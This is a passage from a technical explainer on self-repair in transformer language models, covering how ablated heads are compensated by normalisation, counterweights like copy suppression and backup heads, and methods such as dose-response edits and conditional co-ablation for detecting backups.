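| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
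| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

Removing the heads slightly increased the three smaller models' preference for the right name. Someone looking only at the score would conclude that these heads did nothing useful. In the three larger models, at least half of the loss from removing the heads reached the output.

Later components in the largest model, Pythia-12B, responded to the ablation even though repair was weak. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the most responsive heads at their normal outputs, the score fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. In the original ablation, the changes in all the later heads' direct contributions had added up to only 0.07. The researchers suggest that responses spread over many heads may partly cancel in the sum, but they have not tested this.

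The evidence is too limited to conclude that compensation fades as models grow. It comes from one task with templated sentences and one training run per model size, and most of the decline occurs between the 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameter models. McGrath and colleagues' model was about as large as Pythia-6.9B, yet it restored about 70% at its middle layers. They removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the task and type of ablation may matter as much as size.

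GPT-2 may also be unusual among language models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, even without ablation, neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven open model families, but not in GPT-2.

Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without removing them, by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers. In Pythia-410M, deliberately crude rounding of ten heads reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54, so compensation is not limited to ablation. With more careful rounding, the share of the lost direct contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between.

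### Other tasks

Editing an important component can have a clear effect even when many others compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true or false. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons that carried much of the verdict, then set these neurons to their values on the opposite version of the same statement. This edit reduced the models' margin for the correct verdict by 53% to 57%.

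Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 neurons and directions that could respond to the edited neurons. Of these, 52 reliably shifted against the change and 16 shifted with it. They had chosen candidates whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these counts are weak evidence about the network as a whole. Some of the opposing shifts were large. One neuron in the Qwen model lowered the margin by 5.7 in the intact network and raised it by 8.7 under a strong edit, compared with a total margin of 18.8. Even so, measuring only the output would easily have shown that the edited neurons mattered.

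Evidence on induction heads is harder to interpret. These heads continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they help predict B after the next A. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that the network does not compensate for their loss, but they did not measure this systematically. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes the two larger GPT-2 models it tested as extreme cases of compensation. In GPT-2 large, ablating five induction heads had an effect of 3.6% on the paper's scale, while ablating the full group of 184 heads that includes them had an effect of 108.5%. Ablating 184 random heads had an effect of a little over 20%.

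A small effect from ablating five heads does not establish compensation, because the other 179 heads may already have been producing most of the behavior and need not have changed. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the five heads' direct effect with their total effect, or measuring whether the remaining heads contribute more after the ablation.

Compensation can also change as a model trains. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) follows one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads during further training on the IOI task, and reports that self-repair for this head grew steadily for a time and then shifted abruptly. A measurement of self-repair in one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

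### What this means for removing a board record

If the same kind of compensation occurs when part of a network's record of a board is removed, even incomplete repair could completely hide the loss from a coarse measure, such as whether the network's top move is legal. For example, suppose the best legal move leads the best illegal one by 4 logits, and the removed record contributes 5 logits to that lead. Without repair, the illegal move would lead by 1 logit. Restoring only 2 of the 5 lost logits would put the legal move back ahead by 1, so the measure would show no change.

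| Share restored | Lead after the removal | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | illegal |
| 70% | 2.5 | legal |
| All | 4 | legal |

When other components restore 70% of the removed effect, the number of illegal predictions doesn't change, but the lead in logits shrinks by 1.5. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as GPT-2 small. They removed name-retrieving heads whose combined contribution exceeded the model's whole lead for the right name, and the model still favoured that name on average.

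One cannot correct for this by assuming a typical rate of repair. If a removal lowers a logit by 0.2, the original contribution was about 0.3 logits at Pythia-12B's repair rate of 32%, and about 0.7 at the Chinchilla model's rate of 70%. If repair is complete, the removal leaves the logit unchanged, however large the original contribution was.

Rushing and Nanda are somewhat reassured that repair is usually partial. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their effect will often leave them looking important. This reasoning is sound for a study that records logits and averages over many inputs, but results from the three smaller Pythia models show that it can fail. Othello-GPT is much smaller still, but we can only guess whether it compensates as fully as they do, since the Pythia results concern a language task.

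A larger problem is that all the shares of repair reported here are for direct contributions to next-token logits. A board record in the middle of a network probably contributes little to any logit directly, because later layers first have to work out from it which moves are legal. If the direct effect is zero, the formula for self-repair reduces to the change in the logit. The table shows what the formula would then give for three records.

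| Record | Change in the logit | Change in direct effect | Self-repair by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Used, and a later layer rebuilds it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Used, and nothing replaces it | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The formula gives zero both for the unused record and for the one that a later layer rebuilds, so it can't distinguish them, and it wasn't designed to. Rushing and Nanda call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation of their work and don't claim that their findings apply to other kinds of repair. Direct effects can miss much of a layer's influence. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects.

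Removing a component also differs from removing a representation. Ablating a head deletes everything the head writes but leaves what other components have written about the same disc. Projecting out a disc's direction affects all earlier components, but deletes only what they wrote along that direction. Compensation could be weaker after projection, because fewer sources of the disc's colour survive, or stronger, because later layers keep more of the information they need to recompute it.

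McGrath and colleagues leave open whether there is a Hydra effect for features, meaning the properties a network encodes. When attention layer 20 compensated for the removal of layer 18, it may have restored only the lost contribution to the leading token's logit, or it may also have supplied information that later layers would otherwise have lacked. The difference matters for a world representation because a disc's colour remains available for other computations only if the network restores the colour itself, not just the logit of a move. Applying the comparison proposed above for edited discs to a removal would show which of these happens.

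## What causes the compensation?

When an ablation reduces performance by less than the component's direct effect, another part of the network may have taken over the component's function. The gap can be just as large without any replacement, if the remaining signals are rescaled or an opposing influence disappears. The distinction matters for a board record because only a replacement can restore the colour of a disc.

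### Normalisation

The normalisation step before the final matrix divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a component usually shortens the stream. The network then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining components have a larger effect on the output.

Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, S is the length of the vector (x₁, x₂), and the logit of the right answer is 10·x₁/S. In the intact network the stream is (8, 6), and one head contributed (1, 0) of that.

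| | Stream | S | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (8, 6) | 10 | 8 |
| Head removed, S held at 10 | (7, 6) | 10 | 7 |
| Head removed, S recalculated | (7, 6) | 9.22 | 7.59 |

The head's direct effect is 1, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.41. Normalisation offsets 59% of the loss, although no other component changes its output.

Rushing and Nanda derive a general formula for a head with no attention or MLP layers after it. If S′ is the factor after the ablation and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect, then

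Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term enlarges the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly enlarged. A whole logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so even a small change in S matters. If S/S′ is 1.02, a lead of 10 logits grows by 0.2.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation shortens the stream because a head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. They checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, in the model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit that the head had been supporting. Attention and MLP run in parallel in this model, so no component comes after that head, and only normalisation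 can have caused the rise.

In many layers of the models Rushing and Nanda studied, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later changes, including normalisation, offset 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation alone offsets 30%, then normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

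Rescaling at the final step multiplies every logit by the same positive number (leaving aside any constant offsets), so it cannot change which move has the highest logit. It can partly mask the effect of a removal in a study that measures logits, but it can't restore a legal move to first place once an illegal one has overtaken it. Normalisation before earlier layers can have more complicated effects, because it changes how strongly those layers respond to everything else in the residual stream.

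### Opposition that falls away

Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and that a later unit reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7 from the same logit. Together they contribute 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the later unit's −0.7, because that subtraction depends on the head's output. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

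The table compares this counterweight with a backup component that adds nothing while the head is working and 0.7 when it is missing.

| | Head | Later unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, intact | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Counterweight, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both cases the logit falls by 0.3, and the formula for self-repair gives −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. The later unit's contribution also rises by 0.7 in both cases, from −0.7 to 0 for the counterweight, which stops opposing the answer, and from 0 to 0.7 for the backup, which starts supporting it.

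This happens only if the later unit's opposition depends on the head. Rushing and Nanda note that an earlier component could instead drive both the head and the later unit. The later unit would then keep subtracting 0.7 after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full 1.0.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, give the most detailed account of a counterweight in a language model. They studied an attention head in GPT-2 small called L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), which works in three steps:

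1. Earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. The head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's logit, which gives other continuations, such as "war", a better chance.

To check that this is the head's main role, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except lower the logits of words that it attends to and the model already predicts. On ordinary web text, this reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

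The name-mover heads described above copy a name that is already in the sentence, so L10H7 suppresses the name they promote. After an ablation of the name movers, it has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the score before and after ablating all three name movers, and calculated its share of the total repair:

share = (contribution after − contribution before) / sum of these changes over all later heads

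L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer accounted for 39% of the repair. Other heads, which had not strongly opposed the right name in the intact network, began to support it after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues found that these backup heads work by a different mechanism, so copy suppression explains only part of the repair even in this small and thoroughly studied case.

Individual MLP neurons can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues had seen late MLP layers lower the leading token's logit less after an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and found the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact network and lowered it less after the ablation, an effect they call anti-erasure. The layer as a whole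 nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the layer would not have shown that the neuron lowered it.

A single neuron can contribute considerably to the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest one offset at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The strongest neurons varied by token in the Pythia experiment, where no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so a few opposing neurons do not fully explain the compensation.

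### Successive layers that improve the same estimate

Another explanation is that each transformer layer reduces the error in the prediction that the residual stream currently encodes. Rushing and Nanda call this the iterative inference hypothesis and present it as speculative.

For example, suppose the correct value of some quantity is 10, the estimate starts at 0, and each of three layers closes half of the remaining gap.

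| | Added in the intact network | Added with layer 1 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Final estimate | 8.75 | 7.5 |

Layer 1 contributes 5, but removing it lowers the total by only 1.25 because the later layers add more when the remaining gap is larger. Unlike the counterweight, these layers replace most of what was removed, and they never offset layer 1's contribution.

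Rushing and Nanda suggest that, in name moving, an earlier component may write a signal that the sentence needs a name. The first head able to supply one would do so and mark the task as complete. Ablating that head would leave the signal in place, and a later head would respond to it.

One piece of evidence is that the backup heads start to move names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Another is that some heads have a smaller direct effect when their own output is added to their input, as one would expect if that output marks a task as complete. But other heads have a larger direct effect.

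The hypothesis also fits some tasks better than others. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that networks don't compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token. They also point out that some tasks need a circuit of several specialised steps, which a network could not easily repeat layer after layer.

Othello-GPT may refine its board in a similar way. Baldwin's edits to the encoded turn suggested that later layers keep computing disc colours instead of only copying a finished board. These layers could restore a deleted colour as long as they still had access to the moves.

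### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a single ablation cannot show whether a later component switched on because of the damage or was already responding in proportion to the earlier component. They therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

They call the one or two neurons that carry much of a model's true-or-false verdict the core. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the opposite version of that statement. They define the midpoint and the difference as

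m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2  Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

and set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint of these two values, which is the same for both statements and so carries no information about which one is true.

Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then m = 4 and Δ = −4. The table shows the dose that each common form of ablation would correspond to for this neuron on the true statement.

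| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Resampled from a similar true statement | 6 | 1 |
| Mean, if the average happens to be 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Only the mean removes the verdict in this example. Zero ablation pushes the neuron beyond its value for the opposite statement, which makes it a strong edit. Mean ablation can also miss the midpoint, especially if a neuron's two values are close together, because a small error in v then produces a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation of one name mover in GPT-2 small and found that 40% of prompt pairs had doses outside the range from −1 to 1.

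At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it has on the partner statement, with the core shifted there by a matching dose, and recorded how much the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive contribution E means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. They found that E approximately follows a straight line, which they call an affine law:

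E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the unit passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay. The constant *own* is the unit's contribution at λ = 0, which must come from sources other than the core.

For the strongest counterweight they found, a neuron in Qwen, own is about −1.8 and γ about −1.2. On an average statement, the line therefore gives

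normal core (λ = 1): −1.8 − 1.2 = −3.0

signal removed (λ = 0): −1.8

opposite value (λ = −1): −1.8 + 1.2 = −0.6

The neuron opposes the correct verdict at all three doses. Its opposition weakens once the core's signal is gone, but it doesn't replace the core. It switched to strong support, as described in the previous section, only when the experimenters pushed the core well beyond its value for the opposite statement.

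### How much does the affine law explain?

Ahmad and colleagues say that 68 of the 81 neurons and directions from the previous section follow the law. The 52 that shifted against the core are counterweights, and the 16 that shifted with it are relays. The test behind this count checks only whether a unit's slope differs reliably from zero, not whether its response is linear. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

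In a separate test of the response's shape, the researchers fitted each line to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at λ = ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. But joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a curve through the three original points gave about a sixth. The response is therefore smooth and roughly straight within this range, but other smooth curves describe it better than a straight line. Beyond λ = −1 it levels off.

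A smooth response matters more to the argument about repair than an exactly linear one. A backup that switched on only after heavy damage would show no response at first and then a sudden rise, which most of these units don't do.

However, a gradual backup would pass the same test. In the example of three successive layers, layer 2 adds half of the gap that layer 1 leaves. If layer 1's output is x, layer 2 adds

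(10 − x) / 2

This is a straight line with a negative slope, so Ahmad and colleagues would class layer 2 as a counterweight, even though it never opposes the answer. A negative slope shows that a unit contributes more when the core contributes less. Only the sign of the unit's contribution in the intact network shows whether it opposed the answer there.

Some of the units that Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights resemble layer 2. The fitted line for one attention direction in Mistral gives a contribution of +0.22 in the intact network and +0.30 once the core's signal is gone. In the published fits, 19 of the 52 counterweights have a positive value of *own*, so they would support the verdict without the core. Most of these values are tiny, and the units with the largest slopes do oppose the verdict in the intact network. Standing opposition therefore describes the strongest responses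 well, but it doesn't fit every counterweight.

Their results for GPT-2 small raise the same problem. They varied two of the three name movers and measured the ten heads in later layers that earlier work had linked to the task. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Wang and colleagues had named five of the seven as backups. But another is the third name mover, which promotes the right name in the intact network, so a rise in its contribution adds support for that name rather than reducing opposition to it.

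Two of the other three heads showed no measurable response. The third had a curved response, which the researchers traced to L10H7. When they also held L10H7 at its value for the opposite prompt, the curve became nearly straight.

The weights give some independent evidence that the couplings exist before any ablation. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes tended to have larger slopes (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82 in the four larger models). This alignment didn't predict whether a unit would be a counterweight or a relay, and it was about as strongly related to the unit's ordinary contribution as to its slope.

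All results from the larger models come from one true/false task and one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not rule out a dormant unit that activates only after an ablation.

### Why one study gives 30% and the other 4.5%

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. This figure is not directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because the two measure different things.

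| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move the core towards or past its value for the opposite statement |
| Usual effect on the stream | Shortens it | Changes its length little, and can lengthen it |
| What the percentage is a share of | The ablated head's direct effect | The change in one later neuron's contribution |
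| Result | Around 30% on average | At most 4.5% |

Removing a head's normal output tends to shorten the stream. Moving the core towards the opposite value instead replaces one signal with another of similar or larger size, so there is little shortening for normalisation to make up for. The 4.5% figure comes from checking one neuron in each of three models, at four times the normal swap. Within the range of ordinary activations, the highest figure was 0.6%.

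Ahmad and colleagues say that this check does not extend to experiments that delete a component, so their figure does not justify ignoring normalisation in those experiments.

### How could training produce compensation?

A network trained without dropout never has to work with a missing component, so training does not directly reward it for surviving an ablation. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally. They became more cautious because the effect of normalisation follows from the mathematics of the network and the way an ablation changes the length of the residual stream.

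Counterweights can be useful in the intact network. L10H7 improves predictions by suppressing words that earlier layers would repeat too confidently, and its role in self-repair could be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression even in models trained without dropout, but they don't know why networks develop it. Iterative refinement could also improve ordinary predictions, since later layers can correct earlier layers' errors.

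Much of the compensation seems to arise before a model learns to follow instructions. Ahmad and colleagues compared their four models with the versions from before instruction tuning and found that the same units responded in both. In Gemma, all 11 units that opposed the verdict in both versions switched to supporting it at the strongest doses. So these units appear to come from the original training on text, though the comparison doesn't show when they formed or what made them useful.

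### Is "repair" the right word?

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 small as a dormant branch that an ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues examined many of the same heads and concluded that the ablation releases a coupling that was already active, so the effect only looks like self-repair. Their disagreement is partly about words, because a head can respond all the time and still contribute more after an ablation.

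The two descriptions have different implications for a removal test that finds no change.

| | Components respond to damage | Opposition was always present |
|---|---|---|
| Later component in the intact network | Contributes little | Opposes the representation's effect |
| Later component after the removal | Supplies some of what is missing | Opposes less |
| Why the output stays the same | Something else does the representation's job | Opposition already cancelled the representation's effect |
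| The removed information | Still available in some form | Possibly gone |

If components respond to damage, we can infer very little from an unchanged output about how much the representation contributed in the intact network. If the opposition was always present, the removal test correctly measures the net effect, which was only 0.3 logits in the earlier example. The head was still used, since it added 1.0 logits and the later unit responded to it.

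No single description of the compensation fits all the available evidence. L10H7 and the strongest neurons in the dose experiments mainly suppress the answer less, while some backup heads begin to promote it. Normalisation fits neither description, because it changes the scale without any response from another component.

A counterweight has a further limitation for a board record. Suppose a later layer always subtracts 70% of c, the coordinate from the earlier example that is positive when a disc is "mine" and negative when it is "yours".

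| Change before the later layer | c before it | c after it | Colour after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.2 | mine |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | none |
| Edit | −4 | −1.2 | yours |

The layer weakens the edit but doesn't reverse it, and it adds nothing after the removal. This weakening can't fully explain why Li and colleagues saw the original colour of the disc on C4 return after layer 6. Some part of the network must still have had information about the original colour.

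## Can removing several things at once expose a hidden backup?

In the toy network, removing unit a or unit b alone left the output unchanged, but removing both turned it off. An experimenter can look for the same pattern in a trained network by ablating components one at a time and then together. If the joint ablation does much more damage than the single ones, that suggests the remaining components were compensating when only one was removed.

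### The interaction term

Let Y(M) be the output after an experimenter removes the set of components M, and let E(M) be the resulting loss:

E(M) = Y(nothing removed) − Y(M)

For two components a and b, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b)

The table gives the interaction for three simple arrangements in which the full output is 1.

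| Arrangement | E(a) | E(b) | E(a, b) | I(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds ½ to the output | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction doesn't always mean there is a backup. In the earlier comparison of a counterweight with a backup, a head added 1.0 to a logit, and removing it lowered the logit by only 0.3 in both cases. The interaction is also the same in both.

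| Later unit | E(head) | E(unit) | E(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Removing the head and the later unit together shows whether the later unit is a counterweight or a backup. If it is a counterweight, removing both does no more damage than removing the head alone. If it is a backup, the loss rises from 0.3 to 1.0.

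The interaction also depends on how one measures the output. In the earlier example of two copies that each add 5 to a logit, removing either copy lowers the logit by 5 and removing both lowers it by 10, so the interaction is zero. Measured in probabilities, removing either copy lowers the output by about 0.007 and removing both lowers it by 0.5, so the interaction is about 0.49. Neither copy responds to the loss of the other, so this interaction comes entirely from the curve that converts logits to probabilities.

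*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that, in networks trained to reverse or sort sequences, ablating a group of early-layer components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from ablating each one alone.

With more than two components, there are also interactions among larger groups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the joint effect of removing a set is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset T of two or more components:

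I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) · E(A), summed over all subsets A of T

Here |T| is the number of components in T. If a network holds three copies of a fact and needs only one, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Only the interaction of all three, which is 1, reveals the copies.

### Does an explanation respond to removals as the network does?

Wang and colleagues made joint removal part of a test for explanations. They attribute GPT-2 small's ability to complete sentences about Mary and John to a circuit of 26 attention heads. When these heads run normally and all other heads output their averages, the average score is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56.

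A circuit can do well on this check and still omit a backup. Suppose that a network contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. An explanation that includes only C₁ performs as well as the whole network. But if one removes C₁ from both, the explanation has nothing left, while the network still answers correctly by using C₂. The completeness criterion therefore requires the following difference to be small for every subset K of the circuit:

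| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads, K, from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared the two scores. The scores stayed close when K was chosen at random or was a single functional group of heads. But when they built K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score. The sets found this way mixed heads from several groups and usually had no clear interpretation, so the circuit is incomplete in ways that nobody has explained.

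The first check alone can't establish that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, yet removing heads at random was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The same reasoning applies to a board record. Suppose someone explains Othello-GPT's legal moves by saying that the network reads them from the record at layer 5. Under that explanation, removing the record should stop the network from finding legal moves. If the network finds them anyway, the explanation is incomplete, but the network may still use the record when it is there.

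### Conditional co-ablation

The completeness test can show that an explanation is missing something, but not what. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find the missing part. The experimenter chooses a main set S, such as the three name movers, and ranks every other component by how much more it matters once S is removed.

Let z(M) be the logits after removing the set M. The effect of removing a candidate u, first from the intact network and then from the network without S, is

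δ(u) = z(nothing removed) − z(u)

δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u)

Each effect is a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. Gong and colleagues reduce such a list v to a single number:

size(v) = Σ pᵢ · (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact network gives to token i, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ discards any change that shifts all logits equally, because such a shift doesn't affect the probabilities. The weights make changes to likely tokens count more. After averaging the size over many prompts, the score for u is

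growth(u) = size(δ(u | S)) − size(δ(u))

An irrelevant component has almost no effect in either condition, so its growth is near zero. Growth is also near zero for a component that matters equally in both conditions, but it is positive for a backup.

Because the score compares sizes, it can also distinguish the backup from the counterweight in the example above. If size is the square of the effect on the logit, the backup's size rises from 0 to 0.49, while the counterweight's falls from 0.49 to 0. A measure that keeps the sign would give both a rise of 0.7. Gong and colleagues tried such a measure, the change in each head's direct contribution to the correct name, and its top eight heads repeatedly included L10H7, the suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues had studied.

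### Why measurements on the intact network can fail

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on an intact network can't tell a backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof uses a small model with a main set S, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is missing. Both b and n have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The logits are

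z = k + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where k is a fixed list of logits and w is the contribution that the network needs.

1. With S present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Removing b or changing it slightly has no effect.
2. The component n doesn't appear in the formula, so removing or changing it has no effect either.
3. In the intact network, b and n therefore have the same activation, the same derivative and the same ablation effect. Any score computed from these three measurements must rank them equally.
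4. Without S, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. The output is still k + w, because b now supplies w.
5. Removing b as well deletes w, while removing n still changes nothing. Only b has positive growth.

The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding a backup by comparing components or examining the network's weights. It also assumes the backup has no effect in the intact network, which may not be true of real backups.

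A second result connects growth to the interaction term. If S contains a single head s, the definitions above give

δ(u | s) = E(s, u) − E(s) = E(u) + I(s, u)

where E and I now stand for lists of logit changes. The change in u's effect is therefore exactly its interaction with s. For a larger S, it is the sum of u's interactions with every non-empty subset of S. For the three name movers, this sum has seven terms: three with one name mover, three with two and one with all three. Removing S once gives the whole sum, although terms with opposite signs can cancel.

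The method would still miss the three copies described above if S contained only one of them. Either of the other two would be enough, so removing one more would still have no effect. The method could detect the third copy only if S contained the other two.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name movers and the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The intact model's score was 2.57.

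| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times the damage expected from removing them one at a time. Treating the name movers and the backups as two units gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing random sets of heads of the same size had roughly additive effects.

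Even without these eleven heads, the model kept about half its score. The heads' direct contributions also suggest that the eight backups provide only part of the compensation.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, and the other heads' rose by 1.17. Part of the second increase presumably comes from L10H7 and similar heads suppressing the right name less.

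The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. The backups also responded gradually. When the researchers reduced the name movers' output to zero in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This nearly linear rise looks more like the steady couplings Ahmad and colleagues describe than a switch that turns on after damage.

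To measure how well each ranking found the eight backups, Gong and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| How the heads were ranked | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
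| Similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing matched wrong heads | 0.40 |

For the last row, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the score and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads one removes, not just on how much damage the removal does.

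The comparison with 0.665 makes intact-network methods look weaker than they are. Heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers are nearly as easy to find without ablation (0.93). Growth is also less exact than 0.941 might suggest, since only four of the eight backups were among the eight heads ranked highest by growth.

The comparison could also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five likely backups using only the intact model. Growth scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

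They then tested whether including the eight heads with the most growth made the explanation more complete. They removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit, measured how far the score fell in each, and called the difference between the two drops incompleteness. Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads instead gave an incompleteness of 0.50.

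This test is much weaker than the original completeness criterion because it uses only one subset K. A low value also doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an even lower incompleteness of 0.18, although just one of the top eight heads in that ranking was a documented backup.

In another check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with either the eight heads they had selected or the documented backups. The model's scores in the two cases differed by 0.99 on average. With random heads in place of the selected ones, the difference was 1.24, so the selected heads reproduced the backups' role only somewhat better than chance.

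### Other mechanisms and models

Documented backups exist only for this one task in GPT-2 small, so tests elsewhere need another standard. For four kinds of heads, including induction heads, Gong and colleagues ranked candidate backups by growth and by how much repair was lost when they prevented each candidate from responding to the removal. The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

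They also removed the four strongest induction heads from each of eight other models, including versions of Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They then removed ten more heads, chosen by growth. In all eight, removing these ten heads hurt the model's ability to continue repeated sequences more than removing ten random heads did.

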